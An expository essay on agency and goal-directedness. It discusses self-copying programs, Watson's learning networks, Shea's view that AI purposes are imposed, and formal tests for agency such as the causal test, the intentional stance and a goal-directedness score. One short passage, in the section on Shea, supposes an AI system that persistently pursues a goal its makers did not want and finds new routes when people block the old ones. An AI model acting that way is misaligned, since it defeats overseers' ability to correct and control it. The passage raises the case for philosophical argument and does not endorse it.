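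In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) used no score. They filled a computer's memory with 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. Ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, which can move a pointer, add or subtract one, copy a byte from one place to another, or repeat a section. The other values do nothing.

In each round, the computer pairs programs at random, joins each pair end to end, runs the result as a single program and cuts it in half again. The instructions can alter any part of the joined string, so a program can overwrite itself or its partner. If a program copies all 64 of its bytes into the other half, its partner becomes a second copy of it. If the number of copies doubled every round, they would fill the memory in 17 rounds, since $2^{17} = 131{,}072$. But the first few partners may overwrite the original program instead.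 When the team planted a single hand-written copier, copiers took over within 128 rounds in only 22 per cent of runs.

Self-copying programs took over within 16,000 rounds in about 40 per cent of 1,000 runs that started from random bytes alone and included occasional random mutations. Without mutations, and with a fixed sequence of pairings, they took over in about 50 per cent of runs. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that self-copying programs arise mostly because programs rewrite themselves and one another.

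A Google team with some of the same members has since revised this explanation. In 2024 the researchers could detect copiers only after they had taken over, when the repetition made the memory's contents much easier to compress. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) worked mainly in a variant of the same language. They used a new test that identifies individual copiers, and they compared several ways of producing new programs.

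| How new programs arise | Average number tested before the first copier |
|---|---|
| Programs run in pairs and overwrite one another | 5,000,000 |
| Random bytes, all equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the byte 64 counted among the instructions | 94,000 |

The byte 64 helps because it can set the two pointers one program's length apart. Interaction is not an especially good way to find a copier, although it is how a copier spreads. When Knierim and colleagues prevented programs from combining copied pieces beyond a certain point, copiers still appeared but did not take over. The fastest methods relied on a person who knew which bytes would be useful.

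Agüera y Arcas and colleagues never told their programs to copy themselves, but the choice of language also had a large effect on whether it happened. They never saw copiers arise in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, although copiers often took over when the team planted one. The shortest SUBLEQ copier they managed to write was 60 bytes long. In their version of Forth, a single byte can copy itself, and copiers took over nearly every run within 1,000 rounds.

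It is less clear whether copying is what these programs are *for*. In Ashby's 1962 argument, zeros also fill a computer's store without anyone favouring them. Unlike zeros, copiers can vary, and later kinds can displace earlier ones. On the selected-effects account, which bases functions on past selection, the copy instruction in a later program has the function of copying. The first copier, like the duplicate bacterium made by lightning, arose by chance and so has no functions on this account.

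### How a network learns to settle in better states

The computer scientist Richard Watson (2023), in *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems*, describes networks that get better at a problem without anyone telling them how well they are doing. Each unit is in one of two states, and each connection favours either agreement or disagreement between two units. A unit switches when that would satisfy its connections better. Eventually no unit can do better by switching alone, so the network settles, often with many connections still unsatisfied. It learns as follows:

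1. The network settles from a random starting state.
2. While it rests there, every connection shifts slightly towards what its two units are doing, so units in the same state become more inclined to agree and units in different states more inclined to differ.
3. A shock randomises the units but leaves the connections alone, and the network settles again.
4. Over many repetitions, the states it reaches most often become easier to reach. Since better states tend to attract the network from more starting points, it finds good ones more and more often.

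For example, suppose four friends choose between two cafés every evening. Ann and Bob are close, and so are Cat and Dan. A close pair scores 3 if they are in the same café and $-3$ if not. Every other pair scores 1 if they are together and $-1$ if not. If all four are together, the total is 10. If Ann and Bob are in one café and Cat and Dan are in the other, the total is only 2, but nobody wants to move. If Ann moved, she would lose Bob's company and gain Cat's and Dan's, and her own score would fall from 1 to $-1$.

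Each evening they start from a random arrangement, and whoever would gain most by moving moves first. Of the 16 possible arrangements, 14 lead to everyone being together and the other two leave the close pairs apart. Now suppose that habits form. Each evening adds a little to the pull between people who end up together and takes the same amount from the pull between people who end up apart. The close friends always end up together, so after a while the pull between them has grown by some amount $x$. The other pairs are together 14 times out of 16 and apart twice, so the pull between them has grown by $\tfrac34x$. When the close pairs are in different cafés, Ann will stay with Bob only if

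$$3 + x > 2\left(1 + \tfrac34x\right),$$

which means $x < 2$. Once $x$ is greater than 2, she joins Cat and Dan. By the original scores this makes things worse, and the total falls from 2 to 0. But Bob then follows her, and it rises to 10.

Watson compares this to delayed gratification. In his view, a whole has more agency than its parts if its organisation helps the parts do what they were already trying to do. He reports similar results in models of social networks, gene networks and ecosystems. He also says learning can lead a network to good states it has never visited.

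However, learning does not always help. If the friends who want to move do so in random order, the close pairs end up apart on half of all evenings. On average, the pull between close friends then grows while the pull between other pairs stays the same, so the split becomes harder to escape. The method depends on better states attracting the network from more starting points, which they generally do but not always.

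The meaning of "better" is also open to question here. The friends' habits and their enjoyment of each other's company combine into a single pull, and an observer who sees only the final pulls cannot separate the two. We can call the result an improvement because we kept the original scores. Watson answers that those scores express what the parts wanted, but someone must then decide that the later connections are habits rather than new wants.

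### Four things a designer can supply

Asking whether a purpose was designed in might mean asking whether a designer supplied any of four things: the *rules* by which a system changes, the *selection criterion* that determines which variants to keep, the *goal* that the finished system pursues, or a *representation* of that goal inside the system.

| | Rules | Selection criterion | Goal | Representation of the goal |
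|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | From the engineer | None | From the user | The dial |
| Lenia pattern | Partly from the researchers, partly from the search | Matter near a disk after 50 steps | None set for the pattern itself | None |
| Self-copying programs | From the researchers | None, though copiers spread in a limited space | None | None |
| Watson's network | From the researchers, but the connections change | None | Set for the parts, through their first connections | None for the whole |

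A selection criterion is easy to mistake for a goal. The Lenia search kept patterns that reached a disk, but those patterns do not look for disks. A system whose designer supplies only the rules can still depend heavily on that designer, as the contrast between SUBLEQ and Forth shows.

### Whether an agent must be able to organise itself

Watson tentatively suggests that only systems able to acquire their own organisation should count as agents. The parts of such a system must be able to form relationships that make them better at pursuing goals together than they were separately. The idea draws on earlier work with Michael Levin and another colleague. Watson thinks a notion of agency would be of little use to biology if a designer always had to build in the intelligence.

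This requirement concerns what a system can do as well as how it came about. An exact copy of a trained network would still qualify as long as it could keep learning. If someone froze its connections, it would no longer qualify, even though it would solve the same problems just as well.

Watson answers the objection that somebody wrote the learning rule and chose the problem by arguing that these do not determine how a system will behave in new situations. His example is a small network that learns to output yes when exactly one of two inputs is on. He shows two networks that get all four possible cases right but divide the work between their units differently. When the inputs can also take values between on and off, which were not used in training, the networks' outputs differ for about half of the possible inputs. Watson concludes that such behaviour depends on "the history of the system,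 the whole system, and nothing but the system".

This conclusion is too strong. If training involves no chance, the starting connections, the examples and the learning rule together determine the outcome. Watson thinks the starting connections explain little of the outcome, but he also says that it depends sensitively on them. That sensitivity makes the outcome hard to predict, as with the weather, but it is still determined. His more modest point, that we cannot explain what one unit does without looking at what the others do, still holds.

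The argument also applies to any artificial neural network that generalises from examples. If it shows that organisms have behaviour of their own, it shows the same for many current AI systems.

### Shea on borrowed purposes

The philosopher Nicholas Shea (2026) draws a sharper contrast between AI systems and organisms in *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*. He accepts that AI agents, unlike rocks and glaciers, have purposes, but argues that these are imposed from outside, whereas organisms have their own. He thinks this holds even when an AI system pursues goals its makers did not want. He argues that purposes in nature arise together with goal-directed behaviour in a way that they do not in current AI.

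Shea thinks AI systems could acquire purposes of their own by the kind of process that produced them in organisms, and he sees "tiny hints" of this already. He also stresses that developers could choose instead to make AI systems into ever more powerful tools, leaving living things as the only source of purpose.

Greater consistency would not be enough to take an AI system down this path, because a system can be perfectly consistent in serving someone else's purpose. Shea (2026), in *Representation and Agency*, does argue that systems become more like agents as they get better at keeping their representations consistent and their behaviour unified.

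Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, make a more concrete proposal for making machines resemble organisms, which is to build machines that assemble themselves from active parts and continually rebuild their own abilities. They note that organisms can set themselves new goals, and they compare agents by the size of the goals they can pursue, from a bacterium's local sugar supply to a person's efforts to stabilise world food prices over the next century. However, an agent can pursue a large goal that it did not set itself. If an economist asked a program to plan a century of food prices, the program's goal would be enormous, but it would come from the economist.

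### Evolution as an outside influence

Natural selection also shapes organisms from outside, and it favoured bacteria that swam towards sugar much as the Lenia search favoured patterns that reached a disk. If a purpose is imposed whenever it was shaped from outside, then bacteria have no purposes of their own either.

Shea can reasonably reply that a torpedo can get its purpose from the navy that builds it, because the navy already wants to sink ships. Natural selection does not want anything, so a bacterium cannot have got its purpose from natural selection that way.

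The self-copying programs are a test case for this reply, because they too spread without anyone selecting them for a purpose. If that kind of origin were enough to give something purposes, the programs would have purposes of their own. Shea can answer that purposes also require goal-directed behaviour. A bacterium changes how often it tumbles as conditions change, while a simple copier runs the same loop whatever its partner contains.

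AI systems with unwanted goals are harder for Shea to explain, because it is odd to say that somebody imposed a goal nobody wanted. He could compare such a system to a torpedo that turns round and sinks its own submarine. The torpedo has failed at the navy's purpose without acquiring one of its own. This comparison works well for a single mistake, but it is less convincing if a system pursues the unwanted goal persistently and finds new ways to reach it when people block the old ones.

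He also can't rely only on people choosing the criteria for training AI systems. Farmers bred sheepdogs for herding, but a sheepdog's hunger is still its own, because a dog that doesn't eat will die whatever the farmer wants. An explanation of why AI systems are different has to identify something they lack besides independence from their makers. The organisational account would answer that they lack the need to keep themselves going.

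Watson would answer the objection about evolution differently. He argues that natural selection leaves much of an organism's organisation undetermined, as training does with a network, and that the organism's own history determines the rest. But selection can also act on how organisms respond to new conditions. If a lineage repeatedly meets unfamiliar foods, the members that handle them better will leave more descendants. In *Biological agency*, DiFrisco and Gawne go further and reject the claim that organisms' agency cannot be explained by mechanisms or natural selection. Watson himself assumes that a mechanism explains how an organism works now. He disagrees about whether we can explain its organisation by tracing the selection of each part separately.

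Babcock and McShea's account does not make agency depend on origins. They think goal-directed things are always directed by something outside them, as an acid gradient directs an oil droplet, and they distinguish this from *self*-directedness. A thing's degree of agency depends on how many layers of control it contains. By that standard, a bacterium and an exact copy built by an engineer would have the same degree of agency, even though the engineer had a purpose in mind and evolution did not.

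## Telling from outside whether a mouse in a grid is an agent

Counting the layers of control in a bacterium requires looking inside it. Other tests for agency use only a system's behaviour, including what it does after someone changes its surroundings. A mouse looking for cheese is simple enough to try several of these tests on.

### A mouse on ice

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, imagine a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy. With probability $p = 0.75$ it ends up on the side it chose, and otherwise it slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$ and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

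$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7.$$

If it chooses left, its chance is 0.3.

Kenton and colleagues propose that an agent is a system that would act differently if its actions affected the world differently. To test the mouse, we change $q$ to 0.1, so that the cheese is usually on the left, and give the mouse enough trials to learn this. After that change, going right succeeds 30 per cent of the time and going left 70 per cent. A mouse passes the test if it learns to go left and fails if it always turns right. Before the change, both kinds of mouse turned right every time and got the cheese equally often, so nobody could have told them apart by watching.

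We can also change only the ice. If $p$ falls to 0.25, the mouse usually ends up on the side it did not choose, so it should choose left to reach the cheese on the right. In general, choosing right beats choosing left by $(2p-1)(2q-1)$. The best choice therefore switches if we reverse either the ice or the cheese, but not if we reverse both.

The test excludes things that produce a useful result by luck. A rock may be the right size to block a pipe, but it would not grow if the pipe were wider.

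A further experiment, in which the mouse gets cheese equally often on either side, tests whether it wants only cheese or wants to be on the right for its own sake. A mouse that wants only cheese stops adjusting to the ice, because it no longer matters where it ends up, while one that wants to be on the right keeps adjusting. Kenton and colleagues also check that the mouse stops responding to the position of the cheese when its choices have no effect on where it goes, because a mouse that still responded would not be doing so to get the cheese.

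Their method groups decisions by the goals they serve, so it counts a person and a robot with the same goal as one agent. It would therefore be little help in deciding whether a flatworm is a single agent or many cooperating cells.

### When the breeder is part of the system

A thermostat alone fails the causal test. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold. But if its designers had known about the cooler, they would have wired the thermostat differently. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat as an agent only when it is taken together with its design process. They say the same of an AI system that learns by trial and error and then stops learning, because the training process adapts to what works but the finished system usually does not.

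The mouse that always turns right might be the product of selective breeding. Suppose a breeder kept the mice that found the most cheese in a grid where the cheese was usually on the right, and ended up with mice that always turn right. If the cheese had usually been on the left, she would have ended up with mice that always turn left. The breeding programme therefore passes the test, even though each mouse fails it. Natural selection could take the breeder's place, which brings the test close to the selected-effects account of function.

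Kenton and colleagues consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them. This is a good reason to study the process, but it does not make the individual mouse more adaptable.

The answer also depends on which variables we include in the model. In another of their examples, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, a factory makes the thermometer, and its readings are correct or incorrect. With all three variables included, the blueprint is a decision and correct readings are its goal. If we leave out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If we leave out the readings instead, the blueprint is a decision whose goal is a certain kind of thermometer.

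### Dennett's intentional stance

Daniel Dennett distinguishes three ways to predict what something will do. We can use physics, which he calls the physical stance. We can assume that it will work as designed, which is the design stance. Or we can attribute beliefs and desires to it and work out what would be rational for it to do, which is the intentional stance. If we assume that the learning mouse wants cheese and that it has noticed where the cheese usually is, we can predict its choice without knowing anything about its brain. Dennett thinks we are justified in attributing beliefs and desires when this helps us predict behaviour.

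McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, give part of this idea a mathematical form. They consider a system that produces an action and receives a sensory signal at each step, and call its pattern of behaviour $\pi$. To describe the system as pursuing a goal, a theorist invents an environment $\varepsilon$ that responds to its actions with signals and sometimes registers a success. The system need not be able to tell when it has succeeded. The description is permissible if

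$$P_{\pi,\varepsilon}(\text{at least one success}) \ge P_{\pi',\varepsilon}(\text{at least one success})$$

for every other pattern of behaviour $\pi'$. The invented environment represents what the system "believes", and the successes represent what it "wants". Neither has to match anything in the real world.

The mouse's behaviour does not determine which beliefs and desires we should attribute to it. If it always turns right, we can describe it as wanting cheese and believing that the cheese is on the right, or equally as hating cheese and believing that it is on the left.

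Every system has at least one permissible description that is empty, in which success is equally likely whatever the system does, so every behaviour is optimal. Requiring the system's behaviour to be the *only* optimal one excludes a mouse that tosses a coin at each step, because if tossing a coin is optimal, so is some fixed choice. But the companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), proves that every system without randomness meets this stricter requirement. The theorist only has to invent an environment in which any departure from the system's actual behaviour ruins its chance of success. A mouse that never turns left can then be described as "believing" that it must never do so, and a rock as "believing" that it must lie still.

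McGregor and colleagues doubt that such descriptions are ever much use, and acknowledge that they cannot yet use their framework to judge which descriptions are better. They suspect that the answer involves limits on memory and reasoning. Suppose a mouse without memory comes to two junctions that look the same and has to turn right at the first and left at the second. If it turns right with probability $r$ each time, it succeeds with probability $r(1-r)$, which is greatest when $r = \tfrac12$. A mouse that tosses a fair coin at each junction therefore does better than any other mouse without memory. Limits of this kind change which behaviours a goal can explain, but they do not yet give us a way to choose between explanations.

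Attributed beliefs must also change sensibly as the system gains experience, but the sensible change can be surprising. Suppose a mouse's goal is to find cheese at least once. Nine times out of ten, its first move takes it past some cheese, which counts as a success even though the mouse does not notice, and it then enters room X. Otherwise it passes no cheese and enters room Y, which looks the same. X has more cheese on the left, and Y has cheese on the right. Turning left succeeds 90 per cent of the time overall, but turning right always succeeds, because a mouse in X has succeeded already. The best mouse therefore acts as if it were certain of being in Y, although it is there only one time in ten. The "belief" that explains its choice leaves out the cases in which the choice no longer matters, so it is not an estimate of where the mouse is.

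### Comparing an agent with a device

In 2018, Laurent Orseau, Simon McGregor McGill and Shane Legg proposed weighing the hypothesis that a system is an agent against the hypothesis that it is just a device. As MacDermott, Fox and colleagues explain in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), the method initially treats simple goals as more probable than complicated ones and assumes that an agent usually takes the best action for its goal but sometimes acts at random. It then uses Bayes' theorem to compare the two hypotheses.

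Suppose we release a mouse once from each square of a nine-square corridor except the middle one, and its first step is towards the middle all eight times. If the mouse is a device with a fixed direction for each square, and left and right are equally likely, the probability of this result is $1/2^8$, or about 0.004. If it is an agent, suppose that its target is equally likely to be any of the nine squares and that it steps the right way 95 per cent of the time. The probability that it is aiming for the middle and gets all eight steps right is $0.95^8/9$, or about 0.074. Including the other possible targets can only increase this probability, so the result is at least 18 times as likely if the mouse is an agent.

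If we observe only one choice, the comparison can't distinguish an agent from a device. A device turns right with probability one half, and so does an agent whose target is equally likely to be on either side. Kenton and colleagues make this objection, and they add that the method relies only on what a system actually does. A ball in a V-shaped trough would roll towards the middle from all eight squares and look like an agent, unless we had included slopes among the possible devices.

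McGregor and colleagues raise a deeper doubt about the method. If every system without randomness pursues some goal as well as possible, behaviour alone does not separate agents from devices. The method then has to rely on its initial weighting towards simple goals, which excludes a goal such as "never turn left or all is lost" only if that goal counts as complicated.

### How much a goal helps us predict

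MacDermott and colleagues replace the choice between agent and device with a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness. It measures how much better we can predict a system's decisions by assuming it is pursuing a given goal than by guessing at random.

To avoid assuming that only perfect agents have goals, they consider every level of competence. For each level, they predict the most random behaviour that would achieve it, so that the prediction assumes nothing except the goal and how well the system pursues it. If $U(d,s)$ is the expected value of decision $d$ in situation $s$, the predicted behaviour for a single decision is

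$$\pi_\beta(d\mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta U(d,s)}}{\sum_{d'} e^{\beta U(d',s)}},$$

where a larger $\beta$ means greater competence. With $n$ options, the score is

$$\max_\beta\;\Big\langle \ln \pi_\beta(d\mid s) - \ln\tfrac1n \Big\rangle,$$

averaged over what the system actually does.

In their example there is no ice, the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, and the mouse can see it. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it $-1$. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction is also 80 per cent, which requires $\beta = \ln 2$, and the score is

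$$0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + \ln 2 \approx 0.19.$$

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets the same score, because its relation to the cheese is just as unlikely to be an accident. A mouse that always turns right scores zero, because it finds the cheese only half the time.

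Any fixed behaviour fits the goal of behaving in exactly that way. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring goals in terms of outcomes instead of actions. This works less well in a tiny grid, because turning right and ending up on the right are the same thing. The mouse that always turns right gets the full 0.69 if we take its goal to be standing on the right.

We also cannot always use the score to tell a goal from the means to it. On the ice, the mouse cannot see the cheese, so once we know where the mouse ended up, knowing its choice doesn't help us predict whether it got the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues prove that in such cases the score for position must be at least as high as the score for cheese. Their result does not cover a mouse that can see the cheese, because that mouse wants to be on the left at some times and on the right at others. Kenton and colleagues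 can tell whether the goal is the position or the cheese by cutting the connection between them.

MacDermott and colleagues tried their measure on software agents in a grid of 40 squares with a cliff along one edge. An agent that always made the best moves scored about 38 when its goal was a single square, but only about 17 when any of three squares would do, because easier success is weaker evidence of a goal. A search for the goal that best fitted its behaviour gave about 34 in both cases. In the three-square case, the agent always headed for the nearest squares, so a narrower goal than its real one described its behaviour better.

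An agent that made random moves a tenth of the time scored 2.4 for its real goal and 26 for the goal found by the search. A goal can therefore predict behaviour well without having produced it.

### Whether agency depends on the observer

Each of these tests leaves something for the observer to choose. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, conclude that we can measure a system's agency only relative to a frame of reference, much as we measure motion. Starting mainly from the 2009 definition by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, they argue that four properties of an agent depend on the frame:

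- Its boundary. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which we can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings.
- The source of its actions. Whether a causal model traces an action to the system depends on the variables in the model.
- Its goal. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees fits the goal of setting it to 20 degrees, and a rock fits the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock.
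- Its ability to adapt. A mouse that always follows the smell of cheese changes direction when the cheese moves, but its rule stays the same. We can count either the direction or the rule as what has to change.

Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal proof for later. They show convincingly that we have to make choices before we can test for agency. Their claim that those choices are arbitrary is less convincing, since some may be much better than others.

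*The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (Samengo, 2017) reaches a similar conclusion from physics. When a system reaches the same end from many starting points, we can no longer tell from its final state where it started, so its entropy has fallen. But the basic laws of physics are reversible, so the lost information must have left the system.

Her example is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that controls a door between two chambers of gas and lets molecules pass only from right to left. Suppose ten molecules are each equally likely to start on either side. They have 1,024 possible arrangements, or 10 bits of entropy, but end up in just one, with all of them on the left. If we treat only the gas as the system, it seems to have the goal of shrinking. If we include the demon, the missing 10 bits are in its memory, the total entropy has not changed, and there is no goal-directed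 system.

Samengo holds that we can ascribe a goal to any process in which entropy falls in this way. This would include a ball coming to rest in a bowl, as long as we leave out the heat it gives off. But she adds that observers ascribe purposes when doing so is an efficient way to make predictions. If the demon worked only some of the time, predictions based on "the gas wants to shrink" would be poor whenever it stopped.

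### Descriptions that survive an intervention

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that frame-dependence would make agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. Abel and colleagues could accept this consequence, so the objection doesn't refute them.

Some descriptions of a system still predict what it does after we intervene, while others fail. For example, if a mouse always turns right on the ice and the cheese is usually on the right, we could say that it wants cheese, wants to be on the right, or wants to turn right. If we move the cheese to the left and give the mouse time to learn, it still turns right, so the first description fails. If we reverse the ice, a mouse that wanted to be on the right would learn to turn left. This mouse doesn't, so the second description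 fails too. The third still fits, but it predicts nothing more than "it turns right" does.

The learning mouse, by contrast, changes direction in both experiments, as "it wants cheese" predicts and "it turns right" does not. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a test of this kind might distinguish true goals from spurious ones, although their own measure does not include it. On the original ice, both mice get the full score of 0.69 for pursuing cheese.

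As defenders of frame-dependence can point out, the observer still has to decide what to change and how long to let the mouse learn, but the observer cannot decide how the mouse responds. Similarly, a train's speed depends on the frame of reference, but choosing a different frame cannot make the train arrive earlier.

### How the torpedo, the droplet and the worm would fare

Every system described earlier has some permissible description in the sense of McGregor and colleagues, so that test excludes none of them. Dennett's own standard is stricter, but the torpedo meets it, because a sailor can predict its course by assuming it wants to hit his ship. The causal test and the goal-directedness score separate the cases more clearly. Nobody seems to have applied them to most of these systems, though, so the following verdicts are estimates.

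| | Passes the causal test alone | Passes with its origins included | Goal-directedness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a bowl | No | Only if someone shaped the bowl for it | High for reaching the bottom |
| Homing torpedo | No | Yes, through its engineers | High for reaching the ship |
| Homeostat | Yes, if its switch settings count as its rule | Yes | High for keeping its magnets within limits, once it has settled |
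| Droplet that leaves a maze | No | Yes, through the experimenters | About 0.19 for each junction with two branches |
| *E. coli* | Probably not | Yes, through natural selection | Low, but above zero, for reaching sugar |

The ball gets a high score only if we treat each of its movements as a decision. Mukhopadhyay's droplets took the right branch at about 80 per cent of junctions, so they score the same as the mouse that finds the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The slime mould would score 0.69 where one route was clearly shorter, because it always took that route, but about zero where the two routes were almost the same length.

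The torpedo fails the causal test because it does not correct itself when someone swaps its rudder wires. The homeostat passes because it corrected itself when Ashby reversed one of its connections. But Ashby also pointed out that anyone who watches the switches as well as the magnets sees a single rule that never changes. MacDermott and colleagues similarly object that the causal test requires us to say which variables set a system's rule and which are ordinary, and that it can give different results for the same system.

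Egbert's simulated protocell passes the test if a chemical stops being useful as food, because it then stops swimming towards that chemical. But if we reverse the effect of its metabolism on tumbling, it never corrects its behaviour, so it fails.

In regenerating tissue, the newts with abnormally large cells come closest to a causal test. Larger cells change what each cell contributes to a kidney tubule, and the tissue behaves differently as a result. To count this as adaptation in Kenton's sense, biologists would have to show that the cells had changed how they build, rather than followed a fixed rule that happens to work for cells of any size.
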